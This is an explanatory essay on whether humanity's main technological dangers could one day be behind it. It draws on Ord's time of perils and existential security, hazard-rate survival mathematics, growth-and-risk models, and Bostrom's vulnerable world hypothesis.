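# Is there a point after which the main dangers of technology are behind humanity?

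## What would it mean for the main dangers to be behind us?

Many philosophers and scientists who study humanity's survival think the present is unusually dangerous, because technology has given humanity the power to destroy itself and we have not yet learned to handle that power safely. Many of them also expect the danger to pass. They think that if humanity survives the next few centuries, the risk will drop to a low level and stay there, and civilisation might then last for millions or even billions of years.

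### Kinds of catastrophe and kinds of risk

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, defines an existential catastrophe in *The Precipice* (2020) as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, meaning the whole range of futures that humanity could still bring about. He distinguishes three kinds, which are extinction, unrecoverable collapse, in which humans survive without civilisation, and unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives but is permanently stuck in a form with little or no value. An engineered disease that killed everyone would be an existential catastrophe, and so would a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. Existential risk is the probability of such a catastrophe over a year, a century or all of time, for example a one-in-six chance in the next hundred years.

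Natural risk comes from hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, which would threaten people even if they had no technology. Anthropogenic risk comes from human activity, and the standard example is nuclear war. Natural risk is much better understood because *Homo sapiens* has lived with it for about 2,000 centuries. In *The Precipice* (2020), a Future of Life Institute podcast episode about his book, Ord said the species could hardly have lasted that long if natural hazards had more than about a one-in-1,000 chance of destroying it each century. Nuclear weapons have existed for less than a century, so humanity's survival since then is much weaker evidence about the risk they pose.

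The distinction between state risk and transition risk bears more directly on whether danger can be behind us. State risk builds up for as long as a situation lasts. For example, an Earth without defences is more likely to be hit by a large asteroid in the next twenty years than in the next ten. Transition risk arises once, during the move from one situation to another, and the usual example is building the first machines more intelligent than people. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*, a reference entry on a discussion site for effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good), traces the distinction to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who calls transition risk "step risk". A transition risk can literally be behind humanity, because a completed transition need not be repeated. To put a state risk behind them, people have to leave the state or make it safer, and they have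 some reason to do so soon. There is no similar presumption in favour of hurrying a transition.

The entry associates natural risks with states and anthropogenic risks with transitions, and it infers that most of the danger now lies in transitions, because anthropogenic risks are so much larger. That inference is hasty, because the danger from nuclear arsenals, which are man-made, lasts as long as the arsenals do.

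### From the time of perils to existential security

The idea that the danger will pass is older than most of these terms. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit wrote that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history. In *On What Matters* (2011), he called the present "the hinge of history" and said that if people acted wisely for a few centuries, humanity would survive "its most dangerous and decisive period". William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, collected these remarks in *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?* (2020) and noted that Parfit barely argued for them. The only argument MacAskill reports is from a 2015 talk, in which Parfit said that a large asteroid could end human history and that the period would be less critical once people had spread into space.

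The phrase "time of perils" comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who MacAskill believes influenced Parfit. In *Pale Blue Dot*, Sagan (1994) imagined a story that might repeat on many planets. A species discovers science and very quickly acquires the power to alter its world. Some civilisations then "place limits on what may and what must not be done" and survive, while others perish.

Sagan's evidence that Earth had entered such a period was partly how long people had taken to discover the dangers of their own technology. Chemists invented CFCs in the 1920s and 1930s, but nobody discovered that these gases attack the ozone layer until 1974. Nuclear weapons date from 1945, but scientists did not understand the global consequences of nuclear war until 1983. Sagan therefore thought it likely that people had yet to discover other dangers of their own making, some of them perhaps worse. He also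 thought that a species happens to develop the technology to destroy itself within the same few centuries as the technology to leave its planet, which made the near future look bleaker to him and the distant future brighter. He did not claim to know how it would turn out, and he allowed that the necessary changes in government, industry and ethics might be too difficult for us.

Sagan judged that a society that gave up advanced technology to avoid its dangers would not last, because envy, competition and the wish for a better life would eventually undo it. Ord is similarly doubtful about slowing down, because if one country holds off, others may go ahead and produce much the same risk. Both therefore look for safety at a later stage of technological development.

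Ord gives the fullest account of the idea. He calls the dangerous period the Precipice and dates it from the first atomic bomb. He explains the danger with an idea he credits to Sagan, that humanity's power has grown exponentially while its wisdom, by which Ord means its ability to make good decisions about its own future, has grown falteringly if at all. He calls the condition after the Precipice "existential security", in which existential risk is low and stays low.

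Security is the first stage of Ord's three-stage strategy. The second is the Long Reflection, a period in which humanity works out what the best kind of future would be, and the third is the fulfilment of humanity's potential, perhaps across the galaxy. Ord puts safety first because no later generation can correct an existential catastrophe, whereas a civilisation that has made itself safe can take its time over ethics. He divides the security stage into two tasks, preserving humanity's potential and protecting it, which EA Forum's *Existential security* matches to short-term and long-term risk. Preserving it means getting through the immediate dangers, for example by preventing a nuclear war in the coming decades. Protecting it means building lasting safeguards, such as institutions able to manage risks that nobody has yet foreseen. Preservation alone would never put the main dangers behind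 us, because a civilisation could fight off one threat after another for centuries and be no better prepared for the next.

Security in this sense requires the total risk over the whole future to stay small. It does not require zero risk, which Ord regards as impossible. The risk per century could keep falling on average, with occasional rises, or it could settle at a level so low that it adds up to little even over a very long time. For example, a constant risk of one in a million per century adds up to about one per cent over a million years.

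The reviewer of Toby Ord's *The Precipice* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews doubts that ethics can wait until humanity is safe. Some moral philosophers hold that it is bad to create people whose lives are not worth living, but not good to create people whose lives are worth living. On that view, a peaceful extinction could be better than a future containing trillions of happy people and a good many wretched ones, while a permanent dystopia would remain terrible. Ord answers that humanity should keep its options open while it is uncertain about these questions. The reviewer replies that survival can close options too, since a surviving civilisation may get permanently stuck in a dreadful condition. This seems right, and it shows why dystopia belongs in the definition, since a world whose tyrants had removed every threat to their rule might be extremely stable even though the catastrophe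 had already happened.

### High now, falling, and low for good

People who say that humanity is living through a time of perils usually mean that existential risk is high now, that it will fall if humanity survives, and that it will then stay low. These three claims are easy to conflate, but evidence for one may not support the others.

Even if the risk is high today, it could be higher in some later century, as MacAskill points out, in which case the greatest danger is still ahead. The risk could also stay high indefinitely, and then humanity should not expect a long future.

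A fall in risk can be temporary, so it doesn't show that the danger has passed. The world's stock of nuclear warheads shrank for decades after 1986, but by 2024 Ord, in *The Precipice Revisited*, considered a new increase the most likely prospect. He also warns that an estimate of risk can fall without anything becoming safer. Climate scientists used to say that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would probably warm the planet by between 1.5°C and 4.5°C, and they have since narrowed the range to between 2.5°C and 4°C. The worst outcomes now look less likely only because scientists better understand how the planet responds to carbon dioxide, whereas cuts in emissions have reduced the danger itself.

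The claim that risk will stay low matters most and has the least evidence behind it. If risk stays high whatever anyone does this century, preventing a catastrophe now gives humanity only a short time before the next one. MacAskill accepts that the usual reasons for thinking such work enormously valuable would then no longer hold. The philosopher David Thorstad bases a critique of current priorities on this point. The people most pessimistic about the present are in an odd position, because their case for acting depends on being very optimistic about what comes afterwards.

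### What existential security is not

Security is different from technological maturity, Bostrom's term for having capabilities close to the maximum any civilisation could feasibly achieve. A mature civilisation would have few new inventions to fear, but it might still use the old ones in a war. A society could also become secure long before its science was complete, if its institutions dealt with each new risk as it came up.

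How dangerous a time is and how influential it is are separate questions. MacAskill defines the influentialness of a time as how much good, in expectation, someone can do then by spending a unit of resources directly rather than investing it for later. If a catastrophe were coming and nobody could do anything about it, the risk would be very high, but nobody would have any influence over it. Conversely, a generation might face little danger of extinction but invent a way to fix its values on the rest of history, which writers in this field call lock-in. One can therefore accept MacAskill's conclusion that ours is probably not the most influential time ever and still think this century is more dangerous than later ones will be.

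A secure world could still suffer a disaster as bad as the Black Death, which killed between a quarter and a half of the people in Europe and perhaps one in ten people worldwide. Civilisation did not collapse, and Ord does not think the plague posed an existential risk.

A civilisation can also be in serious danger when nobody dies. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, US patrol boats tried to force a Soviet submarine to the surface without knowing that it carried a nuclear weapon. The captain ordered his crew to fire it and the political officer consented, which would have been enough on any other submarine in the flotilla. By luck, the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, was on board, and he talked the captain out of it. Ord thinks a launch would probably have led to full-scale nuclear war, though he guesses that humanity would have survived even that. Nobody died, so a death count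 would not reveal how dangerous that day was. For the same reason, a run of quiet years is poor evidence that a civilisation is safe.

### Ord's estimates of 2020

In *The Precipice*, Ord estimated a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. The largest part of this, about one in ten, came from the possibility that an artificial intelligence would surpass human intelligence and have goals at odds with human flourishing. He gave engineered pandemics about one in thirty, and nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage about one in 1,000 each. He put all natural risks together at one in 10,000 per century, so by his estimates humanity causes nearly all of the danger it faces.

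Ord's estimates are one careful person's judgements, since there is no record of past existential catastrophes from which to calculate a frequency. He says that he gives numbers so that others can see where he is wrong. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, a more sceptical treatment of such thin evidence might yield a total risk of one in 1,000 instead of one in six. Present risk would then be ten times Ord's estimate of the natural background risk, instead of well over a thousand times, and the danger humanity is supposed to be passing through would look much milder.

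Ord's view of the risks had changed by 2024. He thought the risk from climate change was lower than before and, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, that the risk from nuclear war was higher. The change in pandemic risk was mixed, because vaccine development had become much faster but AI was making it easier for people with little training to engineer a pathogen. Language models had replaced game-playing systems as the leading kind of AI, and the largest companies on Earth had joined the race to develop it.

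### Proposed goalposts

A goalpost is a condition that, if met, would show that humanity had reached existential security. Carl Shulman, a writer on existential risk, gave seven reasons in a 2022 comment to expect the risk to approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. The EA Forum's *Time of perils* excerpts the comment. Some of his reasons are among the five conditions below.

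- Dangerous discoveries might come to an end, because technology reaches a ceiling or because, in Bostrom's image, the urn from which humanity draws its inventions holds no more that could destroy it.
- Societies might grow rich enough to buy their safety, with protection against natural disasters and cheap, ubiquitous equipment for detecting and killing pathogens.
- New forms of social organisation might let humanity set limits on dangerous conduct and enforce them for as long as necessary.
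- People might come to understand intelligence well enough to build aligned AI, meaning AI that reliably pursues what those responsible for it intend, and such systems could then block threats from AI that does not.
- Self-sufficient settlements on other worlds might ensure that no single local disaster could reach everyone.

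## How low must the risk fall for humanity to last?

A risk that looks small over one century can add up to near certainty over many. Humanity's prospects for a long future therefore depend on how the risk changes from century to century, as well as on how high it is now.

### The survival formula

The hazard rate is the probability of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. To find the chance of surviving a long period, one can divide it into short steps and multiply together the chances of surviving each step. If the hazard rate is δ, the chance of surviving a step of length Δt is about 1 − δΔt. As the steps get shorter, the product approaches

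S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ δ(u) du)

Here S(t) is the probability that humanity reaches time t without an existential catastrophe, and exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The integral is the area under a graph of the hazard rate from now until t. This area, the accumulated hazard, can be greater than one because it is not a probability. An accumulated hazard of 0.1 leaves a 90 per cent chance of survival, a value of 1 leaves 37 per cent, and a value of 10 leaves about one chance in 22,000.

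Humanity has a chance of lasting forever if, and only if, the total area under the hazard curve over the whole future is finite. If that area grows without limit, the probability of survival shrinks to zero.

### If the risk never changes

If the risk per century stays the same, the half-life of civilisation is the length of time it has a 50% chance of surviving.

| Constant risk per century | Half-life | Chance of lasting 10,000 years | Chance of lasting a million years |
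|---|---|---|---|
| One in six | 3.8 centuries | about 1 in 80 million | effectively zero |
| 1% | 69 centuries | 37% | effectively zero |
| 0.1% | 693 centuries | 90% | about 1 in 22,000 |
| 0.01% | 6,930 centuries | 99% | 37% |
| 0.001% | 69,300 centuries | 99.9% | 90% |

If the risk per century stays constant, having survived longer doesn't improve humanity's odds of surviving the next century. At a risk of 1 per cent per century, humanity's half-life is 69 centuries, and it will still be 69 centuries if humanity survives another 10,000 years. Similarly, a radioactive atom's chance of decaying tomorrow doesn't depend on how long it has already lasted.

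Surviving for longer requires a much lower risk. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) calculates the constant risk that would give humanity even a one-in-100-million chance of surviving for a billion years, or ten million centuries. Its figure is about 1.6 in a million per century, though the formula gives closer to 1.8. For a 50% chance, the risk would have to be about seven in 100 million per century. Ord's estimate for the next hundred years, one in six, is about 100,000 times Thorstad's figure and more than two million times the figure for a 50% chance.

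Even if humanity posed no danger to itself, it would probably not last a million years unless it learned to deflect asteroids and survive supervolcanoes. Ord estimates the risk from natural hazards at one in 10,000 per century, which corresponds to the fourth row of the table.

But more than half of Ord's one in six comes from advanced AI, which is largely a transition risk, so the first row is not a forecast based on his estimate. A constant rate suits a state risk such as nuclear war, whereas a one-off risk of one in ten adds about 0.105 to the accumulated hazard and then nothing more. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a forum post criticising Thorstad's work, makes this objection to constant rates in general, though it allows that some danger from AI might persist after the transition.

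### If the risk keeps falling

Now suppose that the risk is one in six in the first century and that the hazard rate then halves every century. A one-in-six risk corresponds to a hazard rate of about 0.182 per century, because exp(−0.182) is five-sixths. (The rate is a little more than one-sixth because it applies only to the shrinking probability that humanity is still there.) The accumulated hazard is then

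0.182 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 0.182 × 2 = 0.365

and the chance of surviving for ever is exp(−0.365), or about 69 per cent. Halving the probability itself, from one in six to one in twelve and so on, gives almost the same answer, 70 per cent.

In *Survival Strategies*, Eubanks (2008) considers what it would take for anything, from computer files to civilisations, to last for ever. He calls a sequence of yearly survival chances "survivable" if it leaves a positive probability of never failing. He compares such sequences by their years at risk, the length of time at the initial level of danger that would be as dangerous as the entire future. In the halving example, where the risk starts at one in six per century, this is two centuries.

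The decline need not be this steep. In *The Precipice*, Ord considers a risk that starts at 1 per cent and falls by a tenth of its value each century. The chance of never suffering a catastrophe is then just over 90 per cent.

But catastrophe can be certain even if the hazard rate falls towards zero, if it falls too slowly. If the hazard rate is 0.182 in the first century, half of that in the second, a third of it in the third, and 0.182/n in the nth, then the risk is below one in 5,000 by the thousandth century and keeps falling. Catastrophe is still certain eventually, because the series 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + … has no finite sum. Each time the age of the civilisation doubles, for example from 100 centuries to 200, the accumulated hazard rises by about 0.126, which multiplies the chance of survival by about 0.88. The age can double without limit, so the chance of survival goes to zero.

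This civilisation's chance of survival falls towards zero very slowly. It has an even chance of lasting 25 centuries, a 17 per cent chance of lasting a million years and a 5 per cent chance of lasting a billion. If the risk stayed at one in six per century, it would almost certainly be gone within 50 centuries.

A hazard that falls as 1/n is on the boundary. Eubanks shows that if it falls as 1/n raised to any power greater than one, it adds up to a finite total. If it starts at the same level and falls as 1/n², the total risk over all future centuries equals that of 1.64 centuries at one in six, and humanity has a 74 per cent chance of lasting for ever. If it falls as 1/n^1.1, the figures are 10.6 centuries and about 15 per cent. Forecasters could not distinguish 1/n from 1/n^1.1 by watching the risk fall for a few centuries, so they could not learn in that time whether humanity could last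 for ever.

Backup copies are one way to make a hazard fall fast enough. Eubanks imagines someone who stores data on a hard drive that has a one-in-two chance of failing each year. Every year she adds another drive and rebuilds any that have failed. The data are lost only if all the drives fail in the same year, and the chance that this never happens is about 29 per cent, even though she adds only one drive a year rather than doubling the number. This works only if the drives fail independently. If there is the same chance every year, however small, of an event that destroys them all at once, such as a giant comet hitting the planet, the data will eventually be lost however many copies she makes. A civilisation will also eventually be destroyed if it removes most of its risks but leaves one that never shrinks.

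### A very long time, or without limit

These examples show two kinds of security. A civilisation is secure for a very long time if its risk is constant but tiny, and secure without limit if its risk falls fast enough for the total to stay finite. Neither implies the other. A constant risk of one in a million per century would keep a civilisation very safe for a million years, but it leaves no chance of surviving for ever. The halving civilisation has a 69 per cent chance of surviving for ever, despite terrible danger in its first few centuries. The constant risk would take about 36 million years to add up to the halving civilisation's total.

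For most practical purposes, it would be enough for humanity to be secure for a very long time, since stars eventually burn out. A civilisation with a billion years in which to fulfil its potential needs its risk to stay low for that long. If the risk were constant, it would have to be about one in 100 million per century to give a 90 per cent chance of lasting the full billion years. For a civilisation with a trillion years ahead of it, the risk would have to be a thousand times lower.

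The formula also gives a fairly exact meaning to the claim that the main dangers are behind humanity: the total hazard still to come is small. In the halving example, half of the total hazard falls in the first century. After five centuries only one part in thirty-two remains, and if humanity had got that far, it would have a 99 per cent chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. If the hazard falls as 1/n, the hazard still to come is infinite at every date, so there is no date after which the whole future is safe. One could only call a limited period safe, such as the next million years.

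### What if the risk depends on technology?

None of this explains why the hazard should fall. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) begins with a model in which the hazard depends only on technology. It assumes that the level of technology, A, rises continuously and without limit, and that the hazard rate at any time is a function of that level, δ(A), and always greater than zero. A level covers everything people know how to do. It might combine a widespread ability to engineer pathogens with good methods of detecting new diseases and developing vaccines. If the inventions of the next few decades create more danger than they remove, the hazard rate rises, and if they remove more, it falls.

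Each level of technology contributes to the accumulated hazard in proportion to its hazard rate and the time humanity spends there. Suppose a range of technology has a hazard rate of 0.1 per century. It adds 0.2 to the total if humanity takes two centuries to pass through it, and 0.1 if humanity takes one. Moving faster along the same path therefore reduces the total whenever the total is finite. If the total is infinite, a temporary acceleration makes no difference, because subtracting a finite amount leaves it infinite.

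Stopping at a risky level makes catastrophe certain in this model, because the hazard rate stays at a fixed positive value forever and the cumulative hazard grows without limit. Going back would not help either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider a great shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924, when the hazard rate may have been much lower. People would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and biotechnological hazards of the past century again, and if this happened enough times, it would presumably end in catastrophe.

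This result concerns the infinite future, and it is easy to overstate. A civilisation that stopped at a level with a risk of 0.001 per cent per century would have a half-life of almost seven million years. Stopping is fatal within a few centuries only if the risk at that level is very high.

A more basic objection is that the danger may come from making discoveries rather than from living with them afterwards. A reader of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an earlier draft of the 2024 paper, suggested that if growth halted for a thousand years, the hazard rate would first drop to near zero, because nobody would be inventing new dangerous technologies. Trammell and Aschenbrenner take up this possibility later in the 2024 paper. If each new technology is an experiment with some chance of disaster, a society that stops experimenting avoids the remaining chances, and whether it is safe depends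 on what it has already invented. In the summary of a newer version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) point out that studies of the trade-off between growth and risk usually treat stagnation as perfectly safe, and that technological development can also lower risk "if any risky technology already exists". Since nuclear weapons exist, a halt today would leave at least some state risk in place.

The remaining risk could also rise over time. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) models a civilisation in which a number of actors each have the means to end it. For example, if the number of actors and the yearly chance that each one uses this power stay constant, the civilisation might have an even chance of lasting 600 years. If the number of actors instead grows by 1 per cent a year, it has an even chance of lasting only about 190 years, even if the technology becomes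 no more dangerous.

The risk could also fall if people kept learning how to handle the technology they had. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of agreements to restrain AI development, a pause ends the risk from rapid jumps in capability, while the risk of running existing systems continues but declines as researchers learn more about safety. In one calculation, a year of safety research cuts the hazard rate to about 36 per cent of what it would have been. If every further year of a pause had the same effect, the accumulated hazard of an endless pause would be finite, and no larger than about one year at the initial rate. That assumption is very optimistic, but it shows that whether stagnation makes catastrophe certain depends on whether learning about safety stops too. It does stop in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, where "technology" includes knowledge of how to prevent disasters.

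The model also gives no reason to expect that safer levels of technology exist. δ(A) can be any continuous, positive function. It might rise for a while and then fall quickly towards zero, which would be a time of perils, or it might rise for ever, in which case humanity is doomed however fast technology advances. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that if technological progress has so far made the world more dangerous, anyone who speeds it up for the sake of safety is relying on "the blind hope that the associated risk trend eventually reverses". They then extend the model by adding a government that can spend some of society's wealth on safety, which could lower the hazard.

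The benefit of moving faster also disappears if safety measures do not keep pace. In another of their examples, the hazard rate is the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor that falls with time as 1/(1 + t)², however fast technology grows. If technology grows as the square root of 1 + t, the total hazard over all time is 2, and the chance of surviving for ever is about 14 per cent. If technology grows in proportion to 1 + t, the hazard rate falls only as 1/(1 + t). Its total is then infinite, as in the 1/n pattern, and the chance of surviving for ever is zero.

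### What uncertainty does

So far each calculation has used a known hazard rate, but nobody knows the real one. This makes a surprisingly large difference. Suppose that someone is 90 per cent confident that the risk is a constant one in six per century and gives the other 10 per cent to a constant risk of 0.001 per cent. She might be tempted to average the two risks, which comes to 15 per cent per century, and conclude that humanity has no real chance of lasting a million years. The correct method is to work out the chance of survival under each hypothesis and then average the results:

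0.9 × (practically 0) + 0.1 × 0.905 = about 0.09

So the chance is about 9 per cent, and nearly all of it comes from the hypothesis she thinks unlikely, that the world is already very safe. In this example, there is a one-in-ten chance that this hypothesis is true, and if it is false, catastrophe will probably come within a few centuries. The 9 per cent therefore does not mean that humanity can make itself safe over time.

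The effect is just as strong with less extreme numbers. The Stern Review, the British government's 2006 report on the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction per year. *Extinction risk and longtermism* points out that this gives about a 90 per cent chance of surviving a century, which seems believable, but less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years, which seems much too low. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought the rate was at least ten times too high. Someone who found 0.1 per cent and 0.01 per cent per year equally credible would put the chance of surviving 10,000 years at about 18 per cent. Using the average of the two rates instead would give 0.4 per cent.

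Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, considers a constant but unknown hazard rate that is equally likely to be anything from zero to some maximum K. After a long time t, the average chance of survival is close to 1/(Kt), which declines far more slowly than the exponential curve for any single rate above zero. If K is one-sixth per century, the chance of lasting a million years is about one in 1,700. If the rate were known to be the midpoint of the range, one-twelfth per century, humanity would have no realistic chance of lasting that long.

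As time passes without a catastrophe, the high rates become less credible and the estimated hazard falls. In the 90–10 example, it starts at 15 per cent per century and would fall to about 3 per cent after twenty centuries of survival. Ord describes this as a change in the observer, not in the risk itself. It is harder to say what humanity may infer from its own record of survival. The mathematics is well established in other fields. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, used it to explain why people discount the near future more steeply than the distant future, because a reward may never arrive and they do not know how likely that is. In the same year, the economist Martin Weitzman found that uncertainty about the right discount rate makes the effective rate decline over time.

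Uncertainty can help only so much. Ord notes that the chance of survival declines slowly only if rates arbitrarily close to zero are possible. If the hazard certainly exceeds some minimum, however small, the chance of survival eventually falls exponentially again. In the 90–10 example, the unlikely hypothesis preserves a meaningful chance of surviving a million years, but over a billion years its risk of 0.001 per cent per century adds up to a hazard of 100, which leaves almost no chance of survival. No spread of belief over constant positive rates can give humanity a chance of lasting for ever, because each of those rates eventually leads to catastrophe. A chance of lasting for ever requires some credence in a future where the total hazard is finite. If the 10 per cent went to the halving example, that chance would be about 7 per cent.

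The answer is therefore roughly proportional to the probability one assigns to a very safe future, which the formula cannot supply. *Extinction risk and longtermism* suggests a 5 or 10 per cent probability that something will ensure humanity's long-term survival. When a reader asked why it should be 5 per cent rather than 0.5 or 50, the writer replied that it was "just my subjective judgement" and that 0.5 per cent seemed too low. The arithmetic behind both Thorstad's very low required risk and the post's hopeful conclusion is correct, to within rounding error. The disagreement is over whether there is good reason to believe in a mechanism that would lower the hazard and keep it low.

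## Will the supply of dangerous inventions run out?

The hazard might fall for good if people ran out of dangerous things to invent. The argument has four steps:

1. Only a limited number of important technologies are feasible.
2. Each brings a risk when people first develop it.
3. A civilisation that lasts long enough will develop all of them and so reach technological maturity.
4. It will then have no dangerous transitions left to make, and transition risk will end.

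Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of grey. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent a technology.

In these terms, the exhaustion argument is that the urn will one day be empty. But emptying it means drawing every black ball it contains, so humanity would reach that safety only if it survived them all.

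### Is there a last invention?

The laws of physics presumably limit what any civilisation can do. A civilisation is technologically mature when its economic productivity and control over nature are close to those limits. It could reach that level without having discovered everything.

The supply of dangerous inventions will almost certainly not run out. The physicist Michael Nielsen argues in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) that most technologies will never be discovered, because matter and information can be arranged in exponentially many ways and probably no computer could search them all. For example, there are about 10^18,000 possible genomes of 30,000 letters, roughly the length of the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19, and only about 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. Nearly all of those genomes would do nothing, but nobody could check them all to find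 the few that are deadly.

Nielsen also points out that an invention's danger depends on its surroundings. Fire is much less dangerous in a city with fire-retardant materials and a fire brigade, and a germ that is harmless to people with immunity may devastate people without it. An old invention can therefore become dangerous when something else changes, so even a complete list of inventions would not identify every danger. Bostrom also counts ideologies and ways of organising people as technology, and it is difficult to see why those should run out, which makes the first premise even harder to defend.

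The argument could rest on a weaker premise, that important discoveries become rare fast enough for their total risk to be finite. A slowdown alone would not guarantee this. If all important discoveries were equally dangerous, and humanity made as many in the next century as in the two centuries after that, and as many again in the following four, the hazard would fall only as 1/n, too slowly for the total risk to be finite.

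There is some reason to expect technological progress to slow. A summary in *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones*, a list of the Stanford economist's work, attributes part of American growth over the past fifty years to rising education and a growing research effort, and says growth at the frontier could therefore slow markedly. It adds that untapped talent in China and India, and eventually AI researchers, could speed growth up. None of this is evidence that few dangerous inventions remain to be discovered.

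Even if the supply is finite, its size matters. If each important discovery has a one-in-1,000 chance of ending civilisation, humanity will probably survive 100 more of them but almost certainly not 10,000.

### Does the danger come when a technology is new?

The second premise is plausible because new technologies sometimes create conditions nobody has seen before. In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, realised that a nuclear explosion might be hot enough to start a self-sustaining fusion reaction in the air or the oceans. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the Los Alamos laboratory, ordered further calculations, which indicated that this would not happen. The first nuclear test confirmed the result in 1945.

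Physicists badly underestimated the yield of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. They predicted that the bomb would release as much energy as 6 million tons of TNT, with a range of 4 to 8 million. It released the equivalent of 15 million tons, about 1,000 times as much as the Hiroshima bomb. The fuel contained two isotopes of lithium, and the physicists had assumed that only lithium-6 would contribute to the reaction, but lithium-7 contributed more energy than lithium-6 did. The blast destroyed much of the test equipment, and the fallout poisoned islanders downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. As Bostrom remarks, it was lucky that the physicists made their mistake in this calculation rather than in the one about igniting the atmosphere.

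Scientists had made a similar mistake about nuclear fission. The blog post *Don't Worry* reproduces an article from about two years before the Manhattan Project began, which reassured readers that a chain reaction in uranium would run out by itself. The French experimenters, who used a large mass of uranium under water, warned that this might be true only of their set-up, but most scientists thought it was very likely true in general.

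Castle Bravo shows that experts can be badly wrong about a new device even when the technology is fairly familiar. By then, the United States had been exploding nuclear weapons for nine years and had already tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952. Developing the hydrogen bomb took a long series of steps, each with a chance of a surprise. Sometimes the surprise comes decades later, as it did with CFCs and the ozone layer. Transition risk may therefore last long after a technology has stopped being new.

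### Russian roulette

People might also stop inventing before they run out of things to invent. In *Life and Growth*, the economist Charles Jones (2016) considers when a society should stop. He compares each new idea to a pull of the trigger in Russian roulette, since nearly all ideas make people richer but a few may kill them.

In the simple version that Jones (2013) gives in a draft of the article, each generation decides whether to do research. If it does, there is a high probability, 1 − π, that its consumption will grow from c to c(1 + g), and a small probability, π, that the research will kill it. If it does no research, its consumption stays at c and it is in no danger. Jones sets the value of death at zero, so research is worth the risk when

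(1 − π) × u(c(1 + g)) > u(c)

Here u(c) is the utility people get from consuming c. Jones uses the function

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1 − γ)

where ū is a constant and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal as people grow richer. (When γ is exactly one, a logarithm replaces the second term.)

If γ is less than one, the value of staying alive rises no faster than consumption, and research remains worthwhile for every generation, provided the growth it brings is large enough relative to the risk. If γ is one or more, the value of life rises faster than consumption. People eventually become so rich that they are better off stopping research, because a third car adds little to a rich person's life and she has more to lose by dying.

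For example, suppose that γ is 2, that research raises a generation's consumption by half, and that it has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in that generation. People should then stop the research once they consume about 34 times as much as someone whose life is only just worth living. If the chance is 0.1 per cent, they should continue until they consume about 334 times that person's consumption.

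In this version, a disaster kills one generation and the next carries on. An earlier draft, Jones (2010), applied a similar model to disasters that would end the whole economy. Such a disaster is certain to happen eventually if growth continues forever, but if growth stops, society "stops playing Russian roulette" and survives indefinitely, unless a disaster has already ended it.

In Jones's simple model, the supply of dangerous ideas never runs out, because each round of research is as dangerous as the last. People become safe only by deciding that they are rich enough and stopping the research. The model is therefore an alternative to the exhaustion argument, but a fragile one. It treats each generation as a single decision-maker, although one country could stop while another carried on. It also assumes that stopping is perfectly safe, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner object that this cannot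 be right if dangerous technologies already exist. Jones says that the simple model leaves out research that saves lives, such as vaccines and airbags. When he adds it, concern for safety can slow the growth of consumption, for example from 4 per cent to 1 per cent a year, but never stops it.

### What if there is a black ball?

Even if people reach technological maturity, they must still live with everything they have invented. This is a state risk, and the exhaustion argument does not address it, because running out of new inventions does not make the existing ones safer.

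Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely" unless civilisation moves far enough out of what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states cannot reliably prevent individuals and small groups from doing what nearly everyone condemns, and the world cannot reliably solve its gravest problems of international cooperation. People's motives also vary widely, so that many act out of self-interest and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

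Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half lasting over a decade. That would be worse than both world wars and the 1918 influenza combined, but humanity could recover. The hypothesis could therefore be true even if no invention ever threatened an existential catastrophe. Bostrom does not claim to know that it is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

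He distinguishes four types of vulnerability. In a Type-1 vulnerability, mass destruction becomes too easy. His example is "easy nukes", an imagined history in which anyone can set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. In the real world a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, but nobody knew this before doing the physics. The threshold for "too easy" depends on how much damage each attack does. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a germ that would kill billions from a single release, civilisation would probably not last more than a few years.

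A Type-2a vulnerability gives powerful actors a strong incentive to cause destruction. Bostrom calls his example "safe first strike". In the Cold War, neither superpower could expect to destroy all of the other's missile submarines, so neither could attack without inviting retaliation. Bostrom imagines a Cold War in which submarines were easy to track, one nuclear explosion could destroy other warheads over a much wider area, and missile launches were very hard to detect. Each side would then have had reason to strike first, if only because it feared the other would.

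In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many people each do a little harm for ordinary reasons, and together they cause a disaster. The example is "worse global warming", in which the emissions from drivers, farmers and others that in reality might warm the planet by about 3°C would warm it by 15°C or 20°C.

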